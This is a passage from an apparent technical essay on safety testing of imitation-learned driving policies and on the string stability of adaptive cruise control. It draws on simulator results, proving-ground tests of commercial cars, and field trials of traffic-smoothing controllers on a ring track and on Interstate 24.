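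SMART's results are harder to interpret. Cornelisse and colleagues contrast its 6% collision rate among copies of itself with its 1.6% rate among replayed human drivers, but the second figure counts only at-fault collisions. Counting all collisions in both settings makes the gap much smaller (6.1% versus 4.4%).

Training SMART on 52 days of human driving instead of 10 minutes cut its collisions among replayed people to about a seventh, but only halved its collisions among copies of itself. We would expect this if a policy trained on recordings of people mostly learns to drive among people. The comparison is imperfect, though, because among replayed people the test scores only the car that made the recording, while among copies it scores every agent, and some of them may have harder trips. The plain clones also did not do consistently worse among copies of themselves. With 30 minutes of data,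 they finished 28% of trips safely among copies and 37% among replayed people, but with 30 hours the two figures were nearly equal, at about two thirds.

Another experiment by Cornelisse and colleagues better isolates the effect of which drivers a policy trains alongside. They trained some policies by trial and error, with each policy controlling one car among replayed human drivers. These policies caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of cases in that traffic, but in 0.8–1.2% when copies of the policy replaced the human drivers. This matches the 2018 result, but with a modern policy and with collisions as the measure.

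### Recorded cars do not get out of the way

A recorded car follows its path whatever happens around it. If the controlled car brakes earlier than the original driver did, the recorded car behind may drive into it, where a person would have slowed down. In 2020, Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues found that a rule-based driver that should never have collided did so about as often as one of their imitators. They suggested that the other cars' inability to react fully might explain this.

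Counting only at-fault collisions removes some of these artifacts. For SMART trained on 52 days of data, it removes nearly two thirds of the collisions. But the rule is crude, because it still counts a collision against the policy when a recorded car cuts in too abruptly for any driver to avoid. In the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, the anchored policies' at-fault rate rose to 2–3%. Cornelisse and colleagues attribute some of these collisions to such cut-ins.

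Replay can also make a policy look too safe. In the attractor game, errors spread partly through demonstrators whom the crowd had pulled into trouble, but recorded drivers don't react to the cars around them. If an imitator brakes for no reason, the recorded car behind it either hits it or continues unaffected. It never brakes in response and disturbs the next car. Replay therefore exaggerates the harm in some single encounters but hides how errors spread through the remaining human drivers. At intermediate shares of imitators, much of the traffic is still recorded, so the 2018 curves cannot show how much danger the growing number of imitators would have caused for those drivers.

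### Traffic that reacts

The alternative is to let a model drive the other cars as well. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) tested several policies this way on 1,000 scenes chosen for their dense interaction. In each test, the policy drove one car, and all the other cars were of the same type. The rule-based cars follow their lane and adjust their speed to the car ahead. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which the tested car caused a collision.

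| Policy in the tested car | Among self-play cars | Among SMART imitators | Among rule-based cars | Among replayed people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.5% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 21.2% |
| SMART | 3.5% | 4.3% | 14.3% | 8.7% |
| Rule-based | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 3.6% |

These rates are far higher than those Cornelisse and colleagues report for similar policies, because the scenes are harder and the rules for assigning fault differ. Comparisons are therefore useful mainly within a single table.

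Replay looks like a harsh test here too, since even the rule-based car causes about twice as many collisions among replayed people as among cars that can react. But replay does not explain the first row, where the self-play policy's collision rate rises eightfold or more when it drives among SMART or rule-based cars instead of its copies. Both of those react. Longer training did not help. Over 100 billion steps, the policy's collision rate among copies stayed near zero, while its rate among rule-based cars stayed about ten times higher and showed no steady improvement. Distelzweig and colleagues think training among more varied drivers would help. They point to GIGAFLOW, an earlier system that gives each copy different reward weights so that some drive boldly and others carefully. However, GIGAFLOW needed 1.6 billion kilometers of simulated driving.

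The SMART row bears more directly on imitation. SMART caused fewer collisions among its copies than among replayed human drivers. It did worst when Distelzweig and colleagues surrounded it with cars that a self-play policy drove slowly and with large gaps, and it caused a collision in 35.7% of those scenes. They suggest that SMART had not learned how to deal with cars that yield so readily. For example, one of the cautious cars waited at the entrance to an intersection for a whole scene, although the recorded driver had gone straight in. An imitator of people may therefore become more dangerous as the traffic around it becomes more careful, which could happen if cautious automated cars replace human drivers.

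Reactive traffic doesn't remove every problem with these tests. Chang and colleagues scored 38 driving programs in replayed traffic, in traffic driven by an imitation model and in traffic driven by SPACeR. The scores from SPACeR's traffic agreed least with those from replay. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that SPACeR's cars react more realistically. They may be right, but scores from erratic traffic would also agree less with those from replay.

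Some developers now train agents specifically to act as the surrounding traffic. *Apollo World* (2026), a simulator from the Chinese company Baidu, starts with agents cloned from recorded driving. Training then feeds the agents' own predicted movements back to them, so that they learn to cope with their own errors, and finally penalizes collisions. While the simulator runs, it checks each predicted movement and can hand an agent to a conventional planner if the movement looks unsafe. To measure how safe a population of imitators is, a researcher would have to turn this fallback off, which the simulator allows. The simulator also supports whole taxi trips, which give errors more time to build up than nine seconds does. Nine seconds is also too short for a long line of cars to develop a stop-and-go wave.

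### Testing a policy as majority and as visitor

Melting Pot, a test suite that DeepMind released in 2021, offers a more general design. It consists of many small multiplayer games in which players may have to share a resource, divide up work or settle on a convention. A developer trains a policy in a game and then tests it alongside agents that weren't part of its training. In resident mode, the policy controls most of the players and unfamiliar agents control the rest. In visitor mode, the policy controls only a few. The score is the average reward of the players the policy controls.

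The two modes can expose different failures. A visitor has to fit in with a convention that others already follow, as a lone automated car does among human drivers. Residents have to keep their own convention working when a newcomer doesn't share it. A policy that has practiced only with copies of itself may do well when it controls every player but badly in both modes.

Distelzweig and colleagues' test resembles visitor mode, with one car among strangers, and adds the case in which every driver is a copy. A driving version of resident mode would put a few human-like drivers into traffic made up mostly of imitators. Melting Pot scores only the policy under test, so a safety test would also have to count harm to those few drivers. These drivers would have to react to the cars around them, so recordings would not work. But the most realistic reactive models of human drivers are themselves imitators,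 trained on recordings of traffic in which nearly everyone was human, and nobody can use those recordings to check how people would drive when surrounded by machines.

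## How a disturbance passes down a line of cars under the same control

Engineers have produced stop-and-go waves with real cars under adaptive cruise control (ACC), which keeps a driver-chosen time gap to the car ahead. These tests involve no copying errors, but they show that such waves can form when every car in a line responds to the one ahead in much the same way.

A line of cars is string stable if a speed disturbance shrinks as it passes from car to car, and string unstable if the disturbance grows.

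### The gain of a single car

Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, model an ACC car with one rule for its acceleration:

$$\dot v = k_1\,(s-\eta-t_h v)+k_2\,(v_a-v).$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_a$ the speed of the car ahead and $s$ the gap between them. The target gap is $\eta+t_hv$, a fixed distance plus the distance the car covers in $t_h$ seconds. The first term makes the car speed up when the gap is wider than the target, and the second makes it speed up when the car ahead is faster. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ set the strength of these two responses.

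If all these constants are positive, a car behind a leader driving at constant speed always settles at its target gap. String stability concerns what happens when the leader's speed changes.

Suppose the cars are all traveling at the same speed with the right gaps, and the car ahead begins to speed up and slow down slightly, in a regular wave of frequency $\omega$. The follower's speed will rise and fall at the same frequency. The size of its swing divided by the size of the leader's is the gain, $G(\omega)$. To find it, let $u$ be the follower's deviation from the steady speed and $u_a$ the leader's. The gap changes at the rate $u_a-u$, so differentiating the rule gives

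$$\ddot u = k_1\,(u_a-u-t_h\dot u)+k_2\,(\dot u_a-\dot u).$$

Substituting waves of frequency $\omega$ for $u$ and $u_a$ then gives

$$G(\omega)^2=\frac{k_1^2+k_2^2\,\omega^2}{(k_1-\omega^2)^2+\omega^2\,(k_2+k_1t_h)^2}.$$

The disturbance shrinks when the numerator is smaller than the denominator. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

$$\omega^2>k_1\,\big(2-k_1t_h^2-2k_2t_h\big).$$

Fast disturbances always meet this condition. Slow ones meet it only if the right-hand side is zero or negative, so disturbances of every frequency shrink only if

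$$k_1t_h^2+2k_2t_h\ \ge\ 2.$$

A car can meet the condition by keeping a longer time gap or by responding more strongly.

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, give $k_1=k_2=0.2$ and $t_h=1.5$ seconds as an example of an unstable controller. They include a sensor delay of 0.1 seconds, but the controller is unstable even without it, because $k_1t_h^2+2k_2t_h=0.45+0.60=1.05$, and stability requires at least 2. A wave with a 21-second period grows fastest, by about 12% at each car, so it is 2.2 times as large after seven cars and 10 times as large after twenty.

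Waves with a cycle shorter than about 14 seconds die out under the same controller, so the nine-second scenes of the driving simulations end before any wave that it would amplify completes one cycle. The damping of these shorter waves fits with what Gunter, Janssen and colleagues found in simulations of a real ACC system, where a moderately long line of cars damped some disturbances even though the system was string unstable.

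### How the share enters

Now mix the copies with other cars. At some given frequency, let each copy have gain $g$ and each of the other cars gain $h$. After a line of $n$ cars of which a share $p$ are copies, the disturbance has been multiplied by $g^{pn}h^{(1-p)n}$. A long line therefore damps it only if

$$p\ln g+(1-p)\ln h<0.$$

If $g=1.12$, as in the example, and $h=0.97$, each of the other cars removes 3% of the disturbance that reaches it. It takes nearly four of them to undo the effect of one copy, and the line stops damping disturbances when copies make up about 21% of the cars. The table shows what a dip of 2 km/h at the front becomes after 50 cars.

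| Share of copies | Size of the dip after 50 cars |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4 km/h |
| 10% | 0.9 km/h |
| 20% | 1.8 km/h |
| 30% | 3.8 km/h |
| 50% | 16 km/h |

In a trial where copies made up 10% or even 20% of traffic, the line would still calm disturbances, and researchers could easily miss that it was getting close to its limit. In this model, the order of the cars does not change the total effect on a disturbance, but it does change how large the disturbance gets along the way. Seven copies in a row more than double the dip before the cars behind them can reduce it, even if copies are rare on the road as a whole.

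Testers can catch an unstable controller early, unlike the failure of the clones at the narrow gap, which never appears in a trial with only one clone. They can measure the controller's gain with a single car behind a leader that varies its speed. But they have to compare the two cars' speed swings, and a test of whether the car keeps a safe distance may not include that comparison.

The value 0.97 is only an illustration, and human traffic often amplifies disturbances too. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, a review by Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), describes a 2008 experiment in which 22 people drove around a circular track. Their smooth flow turned into a traffic jam although nothing blocked the road. If $h$ and $g$ are both above 1, a long line amplifies disturbances whatever the share of copies. Adding copies then slows the growth if $g$ is smaller than $h$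 and speeds it up if $g$ is larger.

The same arithmetic applies to a policy cloned from human drivers. Suppose people have a gain of 0.99 and their clone, through a small copying error, has a gain of 1.01. Nobody would notice the difference in one car, but after 100 cars, a line of people would shrink a disturbance to 37% of its original size, while a line of clones would amplify it to 270%.

### Seven identical cars

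Researchers once expected ACC to smooth traffic. A 2001 study, cited in *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control* (Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues, 2021), claimed that driver-assistance systems in a fifth of cars could almost completely eliminate congestion. Such studies simulated controllers that the researchers had chosen, not necessarily ones that manufacturers would sell. A 2003 study of three real ACC cars, quoted by Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, predicted that lines of them would overshoot substantially when the car in front changed speed.

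Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. A lead car drove set speed patterns, such as alternating between 55 and 49 mph, and the test car followed under adaptive cruise control (ACC). The researchers then fitted the car-following rule, with a delay added, to each car model at its shortest and longest gap settings. All 14 fits were string unstable.

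If we ignore the delays and put the fits' published values into the condition above, the sum ranges from 0.30 to 0.89, well short of the required minimum of 2. Longer gaps also helped less than one might expect from the formula, because in most models the response was weaker at the longest setting. In one model, the gap rose from 0.8 to 2.1 seconds, but $k_1$ fell by more than three quarters and $k_2$ by half.

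The researchers then put seven cars of this model in a line behind a robotic lead car, each with its ACC set to the shortest following gap. The lead car slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each follower slowed more than the one in front of it, until the seventh dropped below 25 mph. This model's ACC does not work below that speed, so it switched off and handed control back to the driver.

The 6 mph disturbance had grown to 25 mph, a gain of about 1.23 per car. The fitted model had predicted that the last car would slow only to about 34 mph. The other fits may therefore also understate how unstable the cars were, though only this fit had a full line of cars to check it against.

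Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues also simulated lines of each model, using the same 6 mph slowdown. With the worst model at its shortest gap, ACC cut out in lines of more than four cars. The best model handled lines of up to 15, but every model failed in longer lines. In some simulations the gap between two cars shrank to zero. The researchers caution that this need not mean a real crash, because the simulation had no emergency braking.

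In the real test, the first follower only had to slow by slightly more than 6 mph, so its driver would have had no reason to complain about the system. The disturbance affected the cars at the back more, although the worst-affected car was running the same software as the first follower.

### Ten cars from seven makes

Ciuffo and colleagues tested whether a mixture of cars would do better than the seven identical ones. In October 2019, at a proving ground in Hungary, they used ten cars from seven makes: Tesla, Mercedes-Benz, Jaguar, BMW, Audi, Toyota and Mazda. They lined the cars up in several orders behind a lead car. Cars that malfunctioned had to leave the line, so not every car took part in every run.

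The first day's tests took place on an almost flat circular platform, where the lead car drove at 30 or 40 km/h, braked and then sped up again. On the second day, the cars drove around a course with slopes and curves while the lead car tried to hold its speed, so any disturbance came from the road.

| Gap setting | Disturbance from the second car to the last, flat track | Flow lost while speeding up again, flat track | Slopes and curves |
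|---|---|---|---|
| Short | more than doubled | 407 cars an hour | grew most |
| Medium | about the same | 106 cars an hour | not tested |
| Long | roughly halved | 4 cars an hour | grew, but less |

The flow figures come from three runs in which the lead car slowed from 40 to 20 km/h. Flow falls because the cars are further apart while they regain speed than while they slow down.

The result for long gaps on flat ground seems to contradict the earlier finding that every model was unstable at its longest setting. One likely reason is that the tests ran at different speeds. The American tests ran at 35 to 75 mph, with fitted time gaps of about two seconds at the longest setting. In Hungary, at 30 km/h, the long setting could give a gap of more than four seconds.

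Slopes removed this advantage. The worst spot on the second track was the bottom of a dip. In one run with short gaps, the first car slowed to 26 km/h there and the last to almost 10 km/h. The lead car's speed barely changed. Lines with long gaps also amplified disturbances on this track, but the cars after the first few added little. Ciuffo and colleagues think this may be because those cars met the disturbance at a different point on the slope.

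No cars crashed in these tests, but in several cases a driver or the automatic emergency brakes had to intervene. The researchers calculated the time to collision, which is how long a car would take to hit the one ahead if neither changed speed. With short gaps on the hilly course, this time often fell below four seconds for the cars at the back, and sometimes below 1.5 seconds, which safety researchers consider clearly dangerous. The researchers, who were riding in the cars, were not confident that even expert drivers could have avoided a crash if the lead car had braked harder.

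The cars had different controllers, but they all followed the car immediately ahead at a set time gap, and most responded to it after 1 to 1.5 seconds. These similarities were enough to make the line behave much like the seven identical cars. When estimating $p$ for this kind of failure, we should therefore count every car with a gain above 1, whoever made it.

Mixing gap settings, a more relevant kind of variety, did help a little. In some runs on the second track, one or two cars in the middle of the line used the long gap while the rest used the short one. The cars just behind them had somewhat smaller disturbances, and the whole line used 6–10% less energy in the four pairs of runs that the researchers compared. One car, a Toyota, seemed to damp disturbances at every setting on both tracks. But its score depended partly on its place in the line, and Ciuffo and colleagues call for more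 tests before anyone relies on this result.

### On public roads

Victor Knoop and colleagues (2019) drove a line of seven cars from four makes, all with ACC and automated lane-centering, almost 500 km on public roads among ordinary drivers. Ciuffo and colleagues report that the line became unstable when all the cars had ACC switched on, and that the changes in speed caused discomfort and a risk of rear-end collisions. The most dangerous moments came when the lead car slowed, sped up and slowed again. Korbmacher and colleagues report that lines of more than three or four cars became too unstable.

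Other drivers kept cutting in, which made it hard to keep the line together. A driver who cuts in may smooth out the disturbance, or may start a new one by forcing the car behind to brake. An unbroken line of seven ACC cars was unusual in 2019, and the researchers had to arrange one. As ACC becomes more common, such lines will form by chance. If cars mix at random, the chance that a given car and the six behind it are all using ACC is one in ten million when 10% of cars are using it, and about one in 12 when 70% are.

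### Compared with people, and with newer cars

None of these results shows that ACC is worse than human driving. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues say that the systems they tested might still amplify disturbances less than people do. Korbmacher and colleagues conclude that commercial ACC often does worse than people, but the study they cite for this measured reaction times and didn't compare a line of ACC cars with a line of human-driven cars.

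Ciuffo and colleagues provide a more direct comparison, because they also had people drive the hilly course. They measured energy use, which goes up when cars keep braking and accelerating. The following cars used 11–17% more energy than the lead car when people were driving, 24–29% more with ACC at short gaps, and 2–22% more with ACC at long gaps. ACC therefore seems to have done worse than people at short gaps and about as well at long gaps. These drivers may have been better than usual, though, since they were told to drive normally and warned by radio about trouble ahead.

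The most recent papers do not settle how current cars behave. Korbmacher and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the ACC systems on sale were still not string stable. They blame manufacturers for putting comfort and a smooth ride first, which makes the systems slow to respond. But their evidence comes largely from the tests described above, on cars from 2019 or earlier.

*Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (Geffen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for optimism about electric cars, which can adjust their speed faster than gasoline cars. It compares ten electric and ten combustion cars that followed similar leaders under ACC. The typical electric car strayed from its cruising speed by 0.39 meters per second on average, compared with 0.66 for the typical combustion car. In a larger set of recordings, electric cars spent 86%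 less time within one second of a collision, although such moments were extremely rare for both.

These recordings come from OpenACC, a public collection that includes the Hungarian tests, so they describe older cars as well. Ciuffo and colleagues had found no difference in string stability between electric and other cars in their own tests. The two findings are compatible, since a car can drive more smoothly than another and still pass on a slightly larger disturbance than it receives, but only the second property matters for long lines.

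### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is a longer minimum gap, but it reduces the number of cars a road can carry. If cars of length $\ell$ travel at speed $V$ with the target gap, the number that pass a point per second is

$$q=\frac{V}{\ell+\eta+t_hV}.$$

The example controller with $k_1=k_2=0.2$ becomes stable at a gap of 2.3 seconds instead of 1.5. At 100 km/h, with cars 5 meters long and $\eta=2$ meters, the longer gap lowers a lane's capacity from about 2,050 cars an hour to about 1,400.

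Longer gaps may reduce flow less than they first appear to, because an unstable line loses its high flow once someone brakes. On the flat track in Hungary, short gaps gave a flow of about 2,000 cars an hour, but after a large disturbance the flow fell to about what the medium gap provided. Ciuffo and colleagues therefore suggest looking for a gap just long enough to keep the line stable. However, a gap that was long enough on the flat was too short on the slopes.

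A car could also respond to the car two places ahead. Radar can sometimes detect that car from reflections, even when the one in between hides it. *Multianticipation for string stable Adaptive Cruise Control and increased motorway capacity* (Donà, Mattas and colleagues, 2022) models a controller that also responds to the second car ahead, half as strongly as to the first. At a gap of 1.75 seconds, a typical ACC system was unstable until this response was added.

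Donà and colleagues also calculate that the gap could shrink to about 1.05 seconds, raising the theoretical capacity from about 1,800 to 2,700 cars an hour. But they chose this gap to give the same peak gain as the original system, which was unstable, so disturbances would be amplified as much as before. Planners can use the improvement to gain stability, capacity or some of each, but they cannot get the full benefit of both.

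This remedy also depends on how many cars have it. Donà and colleagues simulated lines of 14 followers with different mixtures of ordinary ACC and the improved kind. About 60% of the cars needed the improved system before the last car's disturbance was no larger than the leader's. Crashes became much rarer at far lower shares, but the simulated cars had no emergency brakes, so the crash counts are useful only for comparing the two systems. At least one car on the market already responded to the second car ahead. In a test, a 2021 Tesla Model 3 began to slow for that car even though the one in between reacted very late.

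Cars that communicate by radio can do even better, because each immediately receives data on what the cars ahead are doing. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a test in which communication cut the time gap to 0.6 seconds, from the usual 1.1 to 2.2 seconds with ACC. In another test, four cars that were string unstable with ordinary ACC became stable once they could communicate. *Experimentally-Driven Analysis of Stability in Connected Vehicle Platooning* (2025) studies a line of four connected vehicles that use data from two vehicles ahead, and finds it string stable in simulation.

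*Adaptive Cruise Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a review, reports that a lane could carry at most about 4,000 cars an hour if every car communicates, while ACC alone would make little difference to capacity. The formula above gives a similar figure for gaps of 0.6 seconds. But communication helps only if the car ahead has it too. If 10% of cars have it and they mix at random, only one in ten of those will follow another car that has it. Early buyers would benefit little, which may partly explain why it has spread slowly.

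The newest proposal keeps the ACC rule but changes when the car uses it. Ordinary cruise control holds a set speed, so it passes on no disturbance from the car ahead, but it will run into that car if the driver does nothing. Shang and Wang (2026), in *A Unified Dynamical Modeling Framework for Cruise Control and Adaptive Cruise Control*, blend the two, giving ordinary cruise control more weight as the gap widens. They suggest that commercial systems switch to following the car ahead too early, when it is about 100 meters away.

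In one simulation, ten cars followed one another using ACC values fitted to the 2018 models. Switching to following later cut speed variation by 40% and raised flow by 59%, from 2,240 to 3,552 cars an hour. But the flow figures imply that the average gap shrank from about 32 meters to about 18 at roughly 83 km/h. The lead car's speed varied only gently, between about 21 and 24.5 meters per second, and the rule for the smallest safe gap assumes that both cars can brake equally hard, so the simulation provides little evidence about emergency stops. A more cautious version, which switches to following as early as it can without making the line unstable, still cut speed variation by 35% and raised flow by 16%.

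Manufacturers have little reason to adopt these remedies on their own, because most of the benefit goes to the drivers behind their customers. Ciuffo and colleagues want regulators to require string stability. When they wrote in 2021, no such requirement existed for ACC, which the law treated as a comfort feature that the driver supervised. The first United Nations regulation for automated lane-keeping, adopted in 2020, did not require it either. It sets minimum time gaps, but they are close to the ones the ten cars in Hungary already kept.

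## When a few automated cars calm human traffic

The cars in the ACC tests made traffic waves worse because each one passed on a slightly larger disturbance than it received. A car with a different controller can instead absorb a wave that human drivers have built up. If a handful of such cars can calm a whole road, most of the benefit comes when they are still a very small share of traffic.

### One controlled car on a ring

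In the 2008 circular-track experiment by Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues, small differences in speed grew from one human driver to the next until a stop-and-go wave traveled backward around the ring.

*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern, Cui and colleagues, 2017) repeated the experiment on a 260-meter ring with 21 or 22 cars, one of which had automatic speed control. Each of the three runs tested a different damping strategy. A person drove that car normally at first, and a wave appeared within three minutes. The car then switched to the damping strategy. The table compares the first interval with a wave to the best interval under the damping strategy.

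| What set the special car's speed | Speed variation | Fuel use | Hard braking | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer, with a target speed from the researchers | −80.8% | −42.5% | −98.6% | +14.1% |
| Trained driver, with a target speed from an observer | −49.5% | −22.1% | −76.2% | +9.8% |
| Computer, with its own estimate of the average speed | −54.7% | −28.1% | −74.4% | −2.5% |

Speed variation is the standard deviation of speed across all the cars. The researchers first tried a target of 6.5 meters per second, which cut speed variation by about half and slightly lowered throughput. The 80.8% figure came from a target of 7.5, the best of several settings. The wave came back at 8, faded again at 7.5, and returned when the driver took over. This is good evidence that the one car was responsible, even though each strategy had only a single run of less than ten minutes.

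The evidence on throughput is weaker. In the run with the 14.1% gain, throughput was highest, at 2,133 cars an hour, after the researchers had switched the controller off. In the run where the car estimated the average speed itself, the controller made traffic much smoother, but throughput fell slightly, from 1,755 cars an hour during the wave to 1,711 under control. It had been 2,160 before the wave.

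Stern and colleagues also told the human drivers to catch up whenever a gap opened in front of them, so that none of them would smooth the wave. These instructions may have made the waves stronger than they would be among ordinary drivers.

### How the car absorbs a wave

A driver in a stop-and-go wave speeds up to close a gap and then brakes when the car ahead slows again. A driver who held the average speed would cover the same distance in the same time. The gap ahead would grow and shrink, but the driver behind would be following a car that moves steadily.

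Stern and colleagues' FollowerStopper controller, which produced the 80.8%, does this with a target speed $U$ and three gap thresholds, $s_1<s_2<s_3$. If $s$ is the current gap and $w$ is the smaller of $U$ and the speed of the car ahead, the controller commands the speed

$$v_{\text{cmd}}=\begin{cases}0 & s\le s_1\\[2pt] w\,\dfrac{s-s_1}{s_2-s_1} & s_1<s\le s_2\\[6pt] w+(U-w)\,\dfrac{s-s_2}{s_3-s_2} & s_2<s\le s_3\\[6pt] U & s>s_3.\end{cases}$$

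When the gap is above $s_3$, the formula does not depend on the speed of the car ahead, so the controlled car has a gain of zero and passes on none of the disturbance. At shorter gaps it follows the car ahead, and below $s_1$ it stops. The thresholds are 4.5, 5.25 and 6 meters when the controlled car is not closing in on the one ahead, and rise to 7.5, 9.75 and 15 meters when it is closing in at 3 meters per second.

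This is why the target speed $U$ matters so much. If $U$ is above the traffic's average speed, the gap shrinks until the car has to follow its leader again, and the wave gets through. If $U$ is too low, the car holds up the traffic behind it.

The gap also has to be large enough to absorb the wave. If the leader's speed swings by $A$ on either side of the average, at frequency $\omega$, the gap changes by $2A/\omega$ between its smallest and largest values. For a swing of 3 meters per second and a 20-second cycle, that is 19 meters. Other drivers on a highway may move into a space that size, and Stern and colleagues warned that such lane changes could undo some of the benefit.

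The controller that made its own estimate of the average speed based it on the car's speed over the previous 38 seconds, about the time of one lap. When the gap was large, it drove up to 1 meter per second faster than that estimate. It needed no outside information, but its estimate was less accurate, and a second wave formed while it was active, which it then damped as well.

### A single car on Interstate 24

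In November 2022 a group of universities called the CIRCLES consortium tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville, a highway with more than 150,000 vehicles a day and regular rush-hour waves. Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed* describes the five-day test with 100 specially equipped cars. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) examines one of those cars in detail.

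Their controller calculated three accelerations and used the lowest. One moved the car toward a target speed. Another anticipated what the leader would do, so that the car could brake early and gently. The third kept the car below a safe speed,

$$v_{\text{safe}}=\sqrt{2b\Big(s-s_0+\frac{v_a^2}{2b_a}\Big)},$$

where $v_a$ is the leader's speed, $s_0$ is a minimum distance, and $b$ and $b_a$ are the hardest braking that the car and its leader can manage. At or below this speed, the car can stop in time even if its leader brakes as hard as possible, provided that nobody makes an unsafe lane change.

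Hayat and colleagues followed the car through one wave on one morning. Speed variance was 52% lower among the cars up to 400 meters behind it than among those up to 1,400 meters ahead. This is a reduction of about 31% in standard deviation, the measure used in the ring experiment. Oscillations reappeared about 600 meters behind the car, and variance over the 1,400 meters behind it was 5% higher than ahead.

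Hayat and colleagues had no run of the same traffic without the controlled car. As a check, they looked at another lane with no automated car, where the wave passed through without weakening. This makes their explanation more likely, but the evidence still comes from a single wave.

The test also revealed a way the controller could fail. The car's radar sometimes stopped detecting the leader. If the controller kept using the leader's last recorded speed, it could underestimate the speed of traffic, and the car could fall too far back for the radar to detect the leader again. Hayat and colleagues addressed this by having the controller gradually increase its estimate of the gap, so that the car would catch up.

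### The fleet of a hundred

The 100 cars ran several controllers, not just this one. The researchers had trained some of them by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with a reward. A central server also used traffic data to recommend speeds. CIRCLES's *Hierarchical Speed Planner for Automated Vehicles* gives two aims for the test: to save fuel by smoothing waves and to get more traffic through bottlenecks. According to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025), the project's general goal was to improve energy efficiency by at least 10%.

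The consortium expected its cars to make up 1–3% of the traffic, or one for every 30 to 100 human drivers. The single car's effect reached 600 meters behind it, a distance that holds 30 cars if each takes up about 20 meters in slow traffic. The calm behind one controlled car would therefore extend to the next only at a share of about 3%, the top of the expected range.

The results for the whole fleet are much less definite than those for the single car. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a third-party summary of the team's findings, reports a trend toward lower energy use near the automated cars and less variation in speed and acceleration. This does not establish that the fleet calmed the highway, because traffic varies over time and between stretches of road, and cars near the fleet might have used less energy anyway.

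The measurements also add some uncertainty. The 276 roadside cameras covered 4.2 miles and recorded each vehicle's position, but the researchers had to estimate its fuel use with energy models. *Virtual trajectories for I-24 MOTION* (2023) also found missing data and outliers in the raw speeds from these cameras on a day in the following week. Jonathan Sprinkle, a Vanderbilt professor who worked on both the ring and highway tests, told CiTTi Magazine that the ring's fuel saving of about 40% might be smaller on open roads.

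A later paper, *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026), uses more than 500,000 vehicle paths reconstructed from the camera data to estimate how much ideal smoothing could reduce emissions. It does not measure how much of that reduction the 100 cars achieved.

### More automated cars, less traffic

The ring and highway tests each had a single, low share of automated cars. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues varied the share on a test track in China (*Oscillation growth in mixed traffic flow*, 2022). They placed six automated cars in lines of 7, 10, 13 and 20 vehicles, including a leader that held a constant 20 or 30 km/h. The automated cars made up 100%, 67%, 50% and 32% of the vehicles behind the leader.

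Oscillations grew only slightly in the all-automated line and more in the longer lines with more human drivers. Because a disturbance has more cars to grow through in a longer line, whoever is driving, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues repeated the mixed runs with people driving all the cars. Each cell of the table gives the figure for 20 km/h first, then the figure for 30 km/h.

| Share of automated cars | Fluctuation in the line's average speed, all human (km/h) | The same, with automated cars (km/h) | Increase in the line's length |
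|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 1.62 / 1.80 | 0.42 / 0.56 | 30% / 27% |
| 50% | 1.09 / 1.49 | 1.04 / 1.12 | 25% / 30% |
| 32% | 1.12 / 2.31 | 1.10 / 1.12 | 15% / 20% |

Only the line with 67% automated cars was clearly calmer at both speeds. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues conclude that the automated cars had no significant effect at 50% or 32%. The fluctuation in average speed did halve at a 32% share and 30 km/h, but they had only two all-human runs for comparison at that speed, and the growth of oscillations from car to car hardly changed.

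Traffic flow fell at every share of automated cars, because people followed more closely than the automated cars did. Since the leader set the speed, a line of cars stretched by 30% carries about 23% fewer cars an hour. When half the cars were automated, flow fell by about a fifth, but traffic was not much calmer.

On the ring, one automated car in 21 was enough, but it drove differently from the six cars here. The six used an ordinary ACC rule with a time gap of 1.5 seconds, and their settings fall short of the stability condition from the previous section (the sum is 1.58, and it has to be at least 2). Ignoring delays, each of them would amplify the worst waves by about 2%. They helped only because the people they replaced amplified waves more. The car on the ring stopped responding to its leader whenever it had room. The wave also reached it repeatedly, whereas in a line each disturbance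 passes each automated car only once.

Better settings could steady traffic without lengthening the line as much. In Zheng, Jiang and colleagues' simulations of the 20-vehicle line, a stronger response to speed differences made traffic steadier and shortened the line from 252.5 to 247.4 meters. Raising the time gap from 1.4 to 2.6 seconds also made traffic steadier, but it lengthened the line from 251 to 281.6 meters. When they weakened the response to speed differences, two simulated cars collided as the line started to move.

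### Simulations at lower shares

Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller for Interstate 24 with one automated car driving ahead of 24 simulated human drivers. The car's reward fell when any of the 25 vehicles used more fuel. The reward also discouraged strong acceleration and large gaps. They tested the controller in simulated lines of 200 vehicles, where the front car replayed a real drive on the highway.

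On the recording with the strongest waves, automating 4% of the cars raised average miles per gallon across all cars by 20%, and automating 10% raised it by 29%, so most of the gain came from the first 4%. When other drivers could change lanes to cut in, the gains shrank to 15% and 19%, and throughput fell by 5% at the 4% share. On a recording with almost no waves, the gains were only 4–8%.

These figures depend on how the simulation models human drivers. Lichtlé and colleagues used a standard formula for human driving and chose settings that made traffic waves grow at speeds below 18 meters per second. In *CARL*, Poudel, Li and Li (2024) used the same formula with their own settings and found that it produced much more timid driving than recordings from Interstate 24 showed.

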